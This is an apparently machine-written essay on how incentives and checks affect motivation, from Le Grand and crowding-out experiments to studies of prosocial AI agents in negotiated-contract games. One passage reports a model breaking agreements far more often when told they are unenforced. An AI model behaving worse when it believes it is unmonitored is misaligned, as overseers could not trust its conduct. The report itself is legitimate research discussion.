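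Leigh's worry about house prices does not depend on anyone's motives. An unselfish 18-year-old with £10,000 towards a first home bids up prices as much as a selfish one, so a policy can be robust in Le Grand's sense and still have bad results.

A favourable review in Progressive Britain took the book's aim to be a system that helps staff become knights. That aim is closer to Etzioni's programme than to the 1997 article, which aimed to design policy without knowing or changing people's motives.

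Critics of quasi-markets made the opposite complaint, that competition turns knights into knaves. Le Grand answered in 2011 that this is a question of fact. He cited a survey of British nursing homes in which owners of for-profit and non-profit homes gave similar reasons for their work, most often meeting the needs of elderly people and a duty to society. The survey is weak evidence, because a knave who runs a nursing home would probably give the same answer. It also compares two groups of owners, while the complaint is about how one group changes after competition arrives.

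### When the two motives point to different acts

Le Grand's examples suggest a general test. Suppose that each act *x* open to an agent brings the agent a private return *v(x)* and brings other people a benefit *b(x)*. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

*v(x)* + *w* × *b(x)*,

where *w* is the weight the agent gives to other people. A knave has a *w* of zero, and a devoted knight has a large one. If one act has both the highest *v* and the highest *b*, it also has the highest total for every *w* from zero upwards. The rule-maker then has no need to know *w*, whether the agent is a doctor or an AI agent.

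Under the test, if payment makes people more selfish, *w* falls but their choice stays the same, because the same act still ranks highest. The loss appears in acts that the scheme does not reward, as it might have done with the diabetics.

By this test, a knaves strategy can also be robust. Performance pay passes this test if the hospital rewards exactly what is best for patients. Hume's question of whether each body's interest coincides with the public's is a version of the same test. Le Grand's schemes for GPs differ from performance pay mainly in the form of the reward. The GP gets a better surgery instead of a bonus for each patient treated well, so she is less likely to start putting a price on her effort.

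The test fails whenever the most profitable act is not the most helpful one. Suppose a fund-holding practice has a surplus of £20,000. It could build a consulting room, which would add £12,000 to the value of the partners' building and be worth £15,000 to patients, or hire a physiotherapist for a year, which would add nothing to the building and be worth £27,000 to patients. If the partners value each pound of benefit to patients at *w* pounds of their own, the room is worth 12,000 + 15,000*w* to them and the physiotherapist 27,000*w*. These are equal when *w* is 1, so partners with a lower *w* will build the room. The rule that surpluses must benefit patients allows either choice.

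A rule-maker can sometimes give self-interested people a reason to do what altruistic people would do anyway. When parents gained more choice of school, schools had a reason to turn away children from poor families, who were less likely to do well in exams. LSE's *Creating incentives to improve public services* describes Le Grand's proposal for a pupil premium, an extra payment to schools that took these children. If the payment is worth less to schools than the exam results they expect to lose, only schools that already wanted to help will take the children.

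To set the payment, the government must know which act is better and roughly how much the agent gives up by choosing it. It can do this for school admissions because it knows it wants schools to take poor children. It would struggle with the practice's surplus. A bonus of more than £12,000 would persuade even a knave to hire the physiotherapist, but in another practice the patients might need the room more. The government gave GPs the budget because they know their patients. If it cannot tell which choice is better, it has to leave the decision to the partners, and what patients get will depend on *w*.

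## How checks can weaken cooperation among people

Le Grand's imaginary hospital survived only if its devoted doctors kept working as before when it introduced performance pay. Economists call it crowding out when an incentive or a check makes people less willing to cooperate.

Richard Titmuss argued early on, in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), that paying blood donors makes people less willing to give. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes research from the same period as Titmuss's book in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered, while larger payments raised it again. Many economists thought Titmuss lacked both evidence and an explanation. *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine “The Moral Sentiments”* (Bowles, 2008) cites a later experiment suggesting that Titmuss may have been right, at least about women.

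In 1997 the economist Bruno Frey used the idea to challenge Hume's maxim, warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves. Economists who follow Hume usually assume instead that, in the notation used above for Le Grand's schemes, a fine changes an agent's private return *v* but not *w*, the weight the agent gives to other people. Bowles calls this assumption separability.

The public goods game shows what happens if the assumption is false. A player with a *w* of 0.6 values the 1.2 tokens that a contribution brings the others at 0.72, which is more than the 0.6 it costs, so the player contributes. Suppose an inspector fines players 0.1 for every token they keep. The fine reduces the cost of contributing to 0.5, but if it also lowers the player's *w* to 0.4, the player values the others' gain at only 0.48 and stops contributing. A fine of 0.7 would still have worked, because it is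 large enough to make even a knave contribute, so weak checks are the most likely to backfire.

Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly fails. Incentives weakened people's moral motives in most of the experiments and strengthened them in a few.

### Four ways a check can backfire

A 2012 survey by Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes, which Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, summarise, identifies four mechanisms.

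People may learn something unwelcome about whoever imposes the check. Bowles describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which German students, as investors, sent money to a partner, who could return some of it. The investor named the sum they wanted back and, in one version, could threaten a fine if the partner returned less. Partners returned less when threatened, and returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Only a third of investors made that choice, and they earned 50 percent more than the others. The threat cut returns by only 8 percent when the investor's demand would have split the gains equally, but by 38 percent when it would have left most of the gains with the investor.

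A check can also lead people to treat a moral decision as a calculation. Juan Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran an experiment with villagers in rural Colombia who lived off a forest. The villagers chose how much to take from a common pool that represented the forest, and for eight rounds they took about halfway between the selfish amount and the amount best for the group. In some groups, members could then talk to one another but not make binding promises, and they took less. Other groups faced an official limit and a fine too small to make full compliance profitable. They kept close to the limit at first, then took more, and in the last three rounds acted almost entirely in their own interest. By then they were giving up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that could talk.

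The effect of incentives on people's motives may outlast the incentives. Josef Falkinger and colleagues ran a public goods game with an incentive that raised contributions very effectively. After they removed it, those players contributed 26 percent less than players who had never had it. An experiment lasting a few hours can show little about how people acquire their values, a process Bowles compares to picking up an accent.

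The remaining mechanism is that people dislike losing the freedom to choose. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) used a game in which an agent, acting as an employee, decides how much of a sum to give up, and the employer receives twice that amount. A selfish agent gives nothing. Before the agent decides, the employer can leave the choice open or impose a minimum, and the minimum should protect the employer against knaves.

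More than half the agents gave only the minimum when an employer imposed one. In one version of the game, 72 agents gave 23 units on average when free to choose and 17.5 under a minimum. Fewer than a third of employers imposed the two lower minimums, and those who imposed the lowest earned half as much as those who left the choice open. Most agents later agreed that a minimum signalled distrust, and employers who imposed one did expect less of them. The experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate agents' resentment at losing freedom from their reaction to learning that the employer expected less of them.

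### When a minimum hurts the employer

Kessler and Leider review several repetitions of this game, which have not consistently found that employers lose by imposing a minimum. In one, the loss was almost as large as in the original (5.3 units against 5.5), but with only 30 agents in each group it was not statistically significant. In another, by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, agents gave slightly more on average under the minimum. A third team found a loss in only one of three experiments with real payments, and only when the minimum was low.

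The individual reaction did reappear in most of these studies. When an employer imposed a minimum, many agents who would have given more gave only the minimum. But the minimum also required a contribution from agents who would have given nothing, and this was often enough to offset the loss.

Kessler and Leider then looked for the conditions under which a minimum does hurt the employer. Their players met a new partner in each of 20 rounds, and the agent could transfer up to 120 units to the employer, which doubled on the way. The minimum was only 4. Before learning who would be the agent, the two could agree, with no way to enforce it, that the agent would transfer 40, which leaves each with 80. Imposing the minimum hurt employers only if four things were all true: the pair had made such an agreement, one player imposed the minimum on the other alone, the minimum was too low to compel much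 effort, and the agent was someone who did not impose minimums when playing the employer. If there was no agreement, or if both players had to consent to the minimum, employers did better with the minimum than without it.

Consent may matter because people who see a check as legitimate have less reason to resent it. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) studied this in *Legitimacy of Control*. According to *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025), Schnedler and Vadovic's later published work found that the hidden costs of monitoring vanish when people regard it as legitimate.

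Employers may still choose checks that reduce what they and their employees earn together. Bowles describes an experiment by Fehr and Gächter with Swiss students in which employer and employee together earned much more when the employer could not offer incentives. But employers who offered the contract an economist would recommend more than doubled their own profits, because they saved more in wages than they lost in work, while their employees earned less than half as much as before. A company's continued use of a check is therefore poor evidence that the check increases total output.

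### Fines for late parents

The most famous evidence from outside the laboratory concerns parents who collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child still there. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, these centres dropped the fine without explanation.

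| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

At the centres with the fine, roughly one pickup in 20 was late at the start and one in nine at the end, so most parents stayed punctual.

Bowles thinks the fine weakened parents' sense that they owed it to the teachers to be on time, and made lateness something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents instead learned from the fine that the owner was lenient, which requires no change in anyone's morals. The contract gave the closing time but not the consequence of missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the owner would eventually exclude the child. Once the owner announced a modest fine, parents had reason to think that nothing worse would follow.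 They tested this over three or four weeks by coming late more and more often, and when the owner removed the fine, they still knew that the owner was lenient. A knave would have behaved the same way, so the parents in Haifa could have lost either their goodwill or their fear of a worse penalty.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success. From January 2013 it fined parents who were late to any of its 32 after-school centres, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin give three reasons. The town consulted parents and others before deciding, justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and raised the fine with the delay and the family's income, with exclusion of the child as a last resort. The threat of exclusion would also have denied parents the reassurance that Haifa's parents drew from their fine. Since the town did all this at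 once and had no comparison group, nobody can tell which part worked.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the Haifa study into a survey that asked online participants how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less often with a fine than without one, and the fine did not change how they judged lateness. This is a weak test of the original result, because survey participants cannot test a daycare owner's reaction week after week.

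### Online workers under control

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, studied 693 people doing paid work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short online jobs. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each worker earned one dollar for going through 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, either entering five pieces of information about a picture or declaring it unreadable. The employer accepted all work automatically, so a worker could declare every picture unreadable and still collect the dollar.

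The workers then got a second set of 20 pictures. About half worked under the same terms. The others learned that they would lose their pay if they declared more than eight pictures unreadable. Herz and Zihlmann made this check easy to evade because they wanted to see the harm a check can do with little gain in discipline to offset it. A lazy worker could call a picture readable and type in nonsense.

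The check reduced the workers' output by 5.5 percent. They skipped fewer readable pictures, as the employer wanted, but made 16.8 percent more errors. Some of those errors were probably on pictures they would otherwise have skipped, but that cannot explain why they got fewer right. An employer who counted only skipped pictures would have judged the check a success.

The loss came mostly from people who had worked hard without supervision. Herz and Zihlmann split the workers by the time they had spent on the first set, when extra time earned them nothing. Output fell by 8.7 percent among the half who had spent more time and did not change significantly among the rest. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, but two other measures, rereading the instructions and following lacrosse, gave similar though less clear results. The loss was also larger on harder pictures. Workers under the check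 did as well as the others on the easiest third and 20.5 percent worse on the hardest third, a difference of only about a quarter of a picture per worker.

The check reduced the number of both very bad and very good performances. That might suit an employer who needs every picture to meet a basic standard, but it would hurt one whose business depends on the hard pictures. Herz and Zihlmann expect that a moderately effective check would often do more good than harm. They warn, however, that the check in their study was introduced partway through a job, which may feel like a withdrawal of trust, and that people who join a company where it already exists may react differently.

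Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found the opposite effect on output. In their online experiment, 244 agents moved sliders to the middle of a line for 90 seconds at a time. Each success earned 12 points for the agent and 12 for the person acting as employer. In some rounds, agents earned nothing unless they placed a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders out of 50. Either the employer or an algorithm on the employer's behalf decided whether to impose the minimum. The algorithm chose at random, but agents did not know how it chose.

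Over five rounds, agents placed about two more sliders when a human employer imposed the minimum, on an average of about 28. A minimum imposed by the algorithm had no effect, and neither did the size of the minimum. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had predicted that control would reduce performance. One reason it did not may be that the agents were paid for every slider, so hard work was not a favour they could withdraw. The human employers chose when to impose the minimum, so comparing performance with and without it is less reliable than if it had been imposed at random.

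Still, agents whose human employer had imposed a minimum were less likely to entrust that employer with any money in a later game. An employer who measured only work on the sliders would have missed this effect.

### How one check can change many minds

In the mechanisms described so far, people react to what a check implies about themselves or their employer. In the model in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm* (Sliwka, 2007), they react to what it implies about everyone else.

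The model has three types of worker. Selfish workers care only about their own payoff, while fair workers also care about the employer's. Conformists act fairly if they believe that fair workers outnumber selfish ones, and selfishly if not. The employer has seen many workers before and knows the true ratio of fair to selfish workers. Each worker knows only their own type, but can see whether the employer chooses to trust or to control, and may draw a conclusion from that choice.

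Let *m* be the share of conformists and *q* the share of fair workers among the rest. The employer earns *FT* from a fair worker who is trusted and *FC* from one under control, and *ST* and *SC* from a selfish worker. If conformists treat trust as a sign that most people are fair, and control as a sign that most are selfish, the employer's expected profits are

control: (1 − *m*) × [(1 − *q*) × *SC* + *q* × *FC*] + *m* × *SC*

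trust: (1 − *m*) × [(1 − *q*) × *ST* + *q* × *FT*] + *m* × *FT*.

Suppose that a fair worker is worth 10 to the employer when trusted and 11 under control, and a selfish worker 2 when trusted and 6 under control. Control then pays with either type, so an employer facing only fixed characters would always use it. If 35 percent of workers are conformists, the profits per worker are:

| What the employer knows | Trust | Control |
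|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of the others are fair | 8.96 | 8.60 |
| 30 percent of the others are fair | 6.36 | 6.98 |

The optimistic employer does better by trusting, and the pessimistic one by controlling, so conformists are right to infer the employer's outlook from the choice. With these payoffs, this holds as long as conformists make up between about 29 and 44 percent of the workforce. With fewer conformists, even the optimist prefers control. With more, even the pessimist would pretend to trust, and workers could no longer learn anything from being trusted. Sliwka shows that an optimistic employer can then make trust believable by also raising the fixed wage, which a pessimist could not afford to copy.

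In this model, behaviour can change a great deal even though *w* never changes for the selfish or fair workers. Suppose 35 percent of workers are conformists and 80 percent of the rest are fair. Then 87 percent of all workers act fairly if the conformists believe most others do, but only 52 percent if they don't. If 80 percent are conformists and the rest are split as before, the figures are 96 percent and 16 percent.

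The model therefore predicts that any population whose members copy what they take to be normal can swing sharply after a single announcement, even if the check is mild, and that the swing is larger when more of them copy. It also predicts that a check does no such harm when members realise that the person imposing it knows no more about the population than they do, because they then learn nothing about one another from the check. This applies to Le Grand's policy-maker, who admits to not knowing what motivates people. But if a company adds a check after reviewing a year of its workers' conduct, the workers may guess what the review found.

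In an experiment in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013), only some employers learned how other agents had behaved before choosing a contract. When these employers chose a fixed wage, agents worked nearly 50 percent harder than under a fixed wage from an employer without that information. The contract was the same kind in both cases, so the difference seems to come from what agents inferred from the employer's choice.

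### Constitutions and the politicians under them

Defenders of constitutions written for knaves reply to Frey that politics makes people knaves whatever the constitution, and that constraining politicians cultivates virtue better than leaving them unconstrained. If so, anyone who wants virtuous politicians should design the constitution as though politicians were knaves.

Hume's account of party supports the first half of this reply. If politicians learn to ignore all opinions except their own side's, loosening the rules will not bring back the honour they have lost. The fair comparison is then between politicians under strict rules and politicians under loose ones, and the honesty of ordinary citizens is not relevant. Frey also wanted checks on politicians, but he would have relied less on devices such as a second chamber and more on citizens, who could overturn laws by referendum and propose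 their own.

Checks on other people can protect a knight's willingness to cooperate. Students at Hokkaido University contributed more to a public good when they knew that others who failed to cooperate would be punished, though their own incentives were unchanged. Bowles infers that they wanted to cooperate but did not want to be exploited. He also reports that low contributors usually give more after other group members punish them, even if the punishers have nothing to gain. A check that serves only the person imposing it is more likely to cause resentment.

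Applied to politics, the experiments on crowding out give Frey's warning only limited support. They mostly involve students and online workers, small sums and a few hours, and none of those described here tested politicians under a constitution. Kessler and Leider found that a minimum hurt the employer only if the partners already had a cooperative agreement, which politicians lack if politics has made them knaves. The harmful minimum was also weak and one-sided, while a legislature's power to refuse money is strong and a good constitution binds every party. Officials usually take office under existing checks, so they have less reason than Herz and Zihlmann's workers to feel that someone has stopped trusting them.

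The warning applies more strongly to people like Le Grand's devoted doctors, who were already doing good work without being forced to. A new, weak check imposed on them from above would meet most of Kessler and Leider's conditions for harm.

Neither side has much evidence about how decades under a set of rules affect people's motives. Bowles's closest evidence is a study of 15 small-scale societies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. People from the societies more involved in markets made more generous offers to anonymous partners and more often refused unfair ones, even though refusing left them with nothing. Involvement in markets had evidently not made them selfish, but trading with strangers differs from working under a monitor, and the study did not follow anyone from one set of rules to another.

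## What rules cannot reach, and what cooperative agents add

The rule on fund-holders' surpluses was the same for a practice that needed a consulting room as for one that needed a physiotherapist. Economists call a set of rules an incomplete contract if it cannot distinguish between all the situations that call for different actions.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents produce good results together. Huang and colleagues argue that when rules are incomplete, no realistic system of fines, bonuses and restrictions gets self-interested agents to the best joint result, but agents that care about one another's welfare can reach it.

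Contracts are incomplete for several reasons. Two parties may both know something that neither could prove to a court, or a clause for a rare event may cost more to write or enforce than it is worth. Some situations are too complex for any contract to describe fully. Parties also sometimes leave a term vague on purpose to keep their freedom.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that much of this need not matter. If the parties can forecast what each will gain or lose and can commit not to renegotiate, they can base the contract on those gains and losses without describing the situations that produce them. Other economists doubt that people can forecast so well or resist renegotiating. Committing not to renegotiate might be easier for AI agents, since an operator can run the contract as a program that the agents cannot change.

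### Situations that a rule has to treat alike

Huang and colleagues describe the world as a set of possible states. The rule-maker sorts these states into groups called cells and knows which cell the world is in but not which state within it, so a rule must be the same throughout a cell. They call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states.

In one of the paper's experiments, for example, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons, and whatever they leave multiplies at the end of each month. If the fish always double, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. In a second version, the fish multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5, at random. Starting from a full lake, the largest catch that still lets the lake refill is 60 tons if the factor is 2.5 and 33 tons if it is 1.5. A contract that sets one limit in advance will be too strict in some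 months or too loose in others.

The cooperation gap measures how much total payoff the agents lose under a rule. For each state, Huang and colleagues take the highest total payoff the agents could reach and subtract the total they get in the best Nash equilibrium under the rule. They then average the difference over states, weighted by probability. This is generous to rules, because it uses the best equilibrium even if the agents would settle on a worse one.

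An incontractible cell produces a gap only when agents gain from the wrong choice and the rule-maker cannot offset that gain. If the partners in a practice gained nothing personally from either the room or the physiotherapist, even a knave would have no reason to avoid the choice that was better for patients.

### Effort that nobody can observe

Suppose two agents work on one program. Each can check its own work carefully, which takes time and computing power worth 3 and prevents faults, a benefit worth 2 to each agent. An agent that checks its work ends up 1 worse off (2 − 3), so a knave does not check, even though the pair together would gain 1 (4 − 3).

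If the rule-maker cannot observe whether an agent checked, any fine or bonus must be the same whether it did or not, so checking still leaves the agent 1 worse off than not checking. A bonus of 100 for each finished task would pay the agent more without making it more careful. A bonus for fault-free work would help if the rule-maker could measure faults, but not if faults appear only months later, when nobody can trace them to one agent.

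Huang and colleagues give a prosocial agent, one that puts weight on the welfare of others, the payoff

*V* = *u* + *λ* × *W*,

where *u* is the agent's own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of everyone including the agent, and *λ* is the weight on that total. A knave has a *λ* of zero. In the example, checking changes *u* by −1 and *W* by +1, so it changes *V* by *λ* − 1, and the agent checks its work only if *λ* is greater than 1. More generally, *λ* has to exceed the agent's private loss divided by the group's gain. A token given in the public goods game costs the player 0.6 and gains the group 0.6, so the threshold there is also 1.

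This *λ* differs from the weight *w* used above for doctors, which applies only to what other people receive. Since *W* already includes the agent's own payoff, *w* = *λ* / (1 + *λ*). A *λ* of 1 corresponds to a *w* of one half, and *w* stays below 1 however large *λ* becomes. The most prosocial agents in this model therefore value others' payoffs almost as much as their own, while a doctor who gives up more than her patients gain values theirs more than her own.

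### How much of the theorem is in its assumption

The main theorem is that the cooperation gap is greater than zero under every rule available to the rule-maker. It assumes strict incontractibility, which means that under every available rule, there is a probability above zero of being in a state where no best combination of actions is an equilibrium.

The proof is short. Agents in equilibrium fall short of the best total in those states and can at most match it in all others, so their average shortfall is above zero. The assumption therefore already contains nearly the whole conclusion. Huang and colleagues also derive a minimum size for the gap: the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from any combination that is not the best. With 100 equally likely states and a smallest loss of 1, the guaranteed gap is only 0.01.

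The more substantial argument is in two results about when the assumption holds. In one, an agent can depart from the best action without leaving evidence. The rule-maker must then treat the two actions alike, so payments cancel out, as they do for the agent that skips its checks.

The other covers a rule-maker who can prove misconduct but cannot punish it enough. The inspector who checks each player in the public goods game only one round in four has this problem if the fine cannot exceed what the player earned that round.

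Huang and colleagues accept that their result does not hold if the rule-maker can observe everything relevant or make unlimited payments. Whether it applies to a particular group of AI agents depends on what their operator can observe. An operator can log every command an agent runs, while a hospital cannot record everything its surgeons do, so some effort that would be hidden in people is visible in agents. Logs are less useful for judging whether the agent should have done something else.

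Prosocial agents close the gap when they have the information to identify the best combination of actions. Huang and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the combination is an equilibrium in every state if *λ* is large enough. A GP who knows her patients has this information. The agents at the unpredictable lake may not, because the fish multiply after everyone has chosen a catch. Unless somebody tells them the growth factor in advance, they know no more than the contract's drafter did.

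An outcome can also be an equilibrium without the agents reaching it. If a task produces value only when two agents both do their part, two prosocial agents that both do nothing are in equilibrium too, since neither can raise the total value alone.

### Five models and a choice of effort

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Two copies of one model played each other once in scenarios that stated the payoffs. In one scenario, two companies that rent out AI models have learned that fraudsters are using such services. Each company decides whether to enforce or relax its safeguards, and whether to put high or low effort into that decision. Outsiders can see the decision but not the effort.

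This is a prisoner's dilemma with an added choice of effort. If both companies enforce their safeguards with high effort, each gets 46 points. The formula behind the payoffs gives the other results when both enforce:

| Points for a company that enforces | Other makes high effort | Other makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| With high effort | 46 | 25 |
| With low effort | 60 | 18 |

With no contract, the only equilibrium is for both to relax their safeguards, at −38 points each.

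In some runs the two agents could first negotiate a contract over as many as five turns. In one condition the contract was only words. In another, a separate model turned it into a program that could fine a player, transfer points or overrule a decision to relax the safeguards. No contract could mention effort. Some agents had a prompt telling them to maximise their own payoff, some had one telling them to maximise the group's, and some had neither. Across the five models, the players reached the best outcome, in which both cooperate with high effort, in these percentages of games:

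| Prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort | Selfish prompt | No such prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Unenforced contract | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, prosocial agents led selfish ones by about 60 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort, the lead shrank to 16 points, a gap that was not statistically significant. Hidden effort therefore accounts for most of the difference, as the theory predicts.

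The table counts games, so a near miss counts as a complete failure. In the safeguards scenario, suppose an enforced contract makes both companies keep their safeguards, but only one makes high effort. This is an equilibrium because the company making high effort would drop from 25 points to 18 if it stopped. Together the companies earn 85 points, compared with a best possible 92 and −76 if both relax their safeguards. Measured by the cooperation gap, these two knaves lose only 7 of the 168 points at stake because effort is hidden.

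The selfish agents in the experiment did much worse than this. Under enforced contracts they earned 63 percent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract. In the safeguards scenario, two knaves reach 85 points only if they settle which one will do the work, and little distinguishes two copies of one model with the same prompt. If neither can predict the other, in equilibrium each makes high effort a third of the time, and the pair averages 64 points.

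Agents given neither prompt changed the most. An unenforced contract raised their success from 9.2 to 88.7 percent, although a knave would have ignored it. The contract could not require high effort, but they usually made it anyway, so they were doing more than keeping to its terms. However, their instructions also told them to honour their commitment, so the result may reflect obedience more than concern for the other player.

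Enforcing the contract gave these agents no further gain, and it may have done harm in a second game, the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too. With hidden effort, agents with neither prompt reached the best outcome in 94.4 percent of games under an unenforced contract and 82.4 percent under an enforced one, and all five models did worse under enforcement. Crowding out would produce this pattern. But the margins of error for single models were as wide as 30 percentage points, and the agents negotiated different contracts in the two conditions, so the enforced contracts may have been worse.

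A smaller test changed only whether the agents believed someone would enforce the contract. Grok 4.1 Fast broke the contract in 4 percent of decisions when told it was enforced and 27.3 percent when told it was not. In the fishing game with selfish prompts, the rates were 51.3 and 84.7 percent. Belief in enforcement clearly improved compliance in this test, but the test covered only one model.

Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's *λ* from its choices in the simpler games, with no contract and no prompt about whose payoff to maximise. Their method assumes that an agent usually, but not always, picks the action with the higher *V*, and it estimates *λ* together with how consistently the agent does so. GPT-4o's *λ* was at least 4.1, but its exact value is hard to determine because erratic play by a very prosocial agent looks much like steadier play by a moderately prosocial one.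 The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates for the other three models were zero. GPT-5.4 mini was more competitive than a knave would be.

Four of the five models have a *λ* near zero, but this does not show that they are knaves. At least some of the prompts cast the model as an adviser to a user, and an adviser who recommends whatever gives the client the highest payoff may be loyal rather than selfish. Such an agent acts as a knight toward its user and as a knave toward everyone else. A population of agents that each serve a different user could then have all the problems of a population of knaves. The estimate also does not predict behaviour once agents can talk. The same four models reached the best outcome in most of their prisoner's dilemmas after an unenforced agreement, even though such an agreement changes nobody's payoff.

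### Fishing with selfish and prosocial agents

In the fishing game, each run had between zero and five prosocial agents, and the rest were selfish. A run lasted up to 12 months and ended early if the stock fell too low to recover. Groups of five prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups with none, and their fish stock lasted about four months longer. For comparison, a steady catch of 50 tons a month would yield 600 tons over the year.

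Contracts did less. Unenforced ones raised the catch by about 30 tons, while enforced ones did not raise it. When the fish always doubled, enforced contracts lowered the catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract. The agents wrote limits that were far too cautious. For example, one group of GPT-4o agents allowed each member 1.5 tons a month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. Agents also rarely corrected such rules, renegotiating in only 12 percent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was clearly inefficient. Because a good contract for the predictable lake is easy to state, these losses come from poor drafting and are not evidence about incomplete contracts.

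The prompt that made agents prosocial complicates the comparison, because it told each agent to maximise the group's catch and said that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. A knave who believed this would fish the same way as a prosocial agent. The experiment shows how well a group does when its members act on the group's total, but not whether training can produce agents that do so when their own reward conflicts with it. Huang and colleagues suggest changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a deeper way to make agents prosocial.

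Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. If four of the five take 10 tons each from a full lake and the fifth takes 60, nothing is left. The fifth agent could have collected the same 60 tons by taking 10 a month for six months, so even a knave has reason to hold back if it expects the fishing to last longer than that. Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can cause a collapse and gains most when no other agent is exploiting the group. Their proofs that prosocial agents do well assume that all agents share the same *λ*. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for signs of prosociality before agreeing to work together.

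### Altruists who are harder to govern

An agent with a high *λ* still counts its own payoff. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) considers a stricter norm, under which every player chooses solely for the benefit of the others. It describes the result using the Berge equilibrium, which the mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium, the other players cannot raise any one player's payoff by changing their choices together while that player's choice stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium instead requires that no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice.

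The two bank robbers are in a Berge equilibrium if both stay silent, because silence is the best thing each can do for a silent partner. Both confessing is not a Berge equilibrium, since each could help the other by staying silent. This norm solves the prisoner's dilemma without changing the payoffs.

Savva and colleagues ask what a planner can achieve with such agents without knowing what they want. The planner's goal lists the acceptable outcomes for every possible set of preferences. The planner designs a procedure in which the agents' messages determine the outcome. The procedure succeeds if, whatever the agents' preferences, its equilibria produce all the acceptable outcomes and no others.

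Maskin studied one such goal, which is to accept any outcome that is the favourite of someone other than a designated "king-maker". A group of at least three self-interested agents can achieve this by having the king-maker name one of the others, who then picks the outcome.

No procedure achieves it among Berge altruists. Suppose three agents choose between A, B and C. Agent 1, the king-maker, ranks them A, C, B, agent 2 ranks them A, B, C, and agent 3 ranks them B, C, A. The acceptable outcomes are A and B, so a procedure would need one Berge equilibrium that leads to A and another that leads to B.

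In the equilibrium that leads to B, agents 2 and 3 must be unable to get agent 1 anything better than B. B is agent 1's last choice, so agent 1's message must force B whatever the others send. In the equilibrium that leads to A, agent 3's message must likewise force A, which is agent 3's last choice. But agent 1 could send the message that forces B while agent 3 sends the message that forces A, and no procedure can produce both outcomes at once.

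The dictatorship theorem generalises this. Suppose agents may rank the outcomes in any order, without ties, and the planner never accepts an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers. Berge altruists can then carry out the planner's goal only if it is always to choose one particular agent's favourite outcome. For self-interested agents, this holds only in groups of two.

Savva and colleagues also prove that self-interested agents can carry out every goal that Berge altruists can, and some that they cannot. They call the loss of these additional goals under Berge altruism the "altruism tax". It arises partly because the planner cannot tell which altruists have deviated from an agreed plan. If two of three self-interested agents send matching reports and the third sends a different one, the planner can treat the third as the deviator. In a Berge equilibrium, the planner has to consider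 that all agents but one may deviate together, so the two who agree may be the deviators.

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It assumes that agents may rank outcomes in any way. That assumption fails if, for example, the agents are people to be matched in pairs and all of them rank being left single last. A planner can then arrange stable matchings among Berge altruists. The theorem also requires that a procedure produce every acceptable outcome in some equilibrium, though many planners would be content with one. Finally, it covers altruism only as a way of playing the game. It does not cover agents with a positive *λ*, who look for their own best choice, as in any Nash equilibrium, but with payoffs that include the welfare of others. Savva and colleagues cite work in which this second kind of altruism brings the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

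The planner in this theorem can carry out any outcome but does not know what the agents want, whereas the rule-maker in Huang and colleagues' work knows which joint result is best but cannot make agents do things that nobody can verify. Prosocial agents help the rule-maker because their own motives guide the conduct that the rules leave open. Berge altruists make the planner's task harder because they do not act on their own preferences, which the planner needs to satisfy. The result is therefore a warning against training agents to defer completely to others, but not against training them to give others' welfare some weight.

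### A slight preference for telling the truth

A motive much weaker than altruism can expand what a planner can achieve. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, define a partially honest agent as one that tells the truth unless lying would give it a better outcome. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017), in *Treading a fine line*, sum up this motive as "Do not lie if you do not have to".

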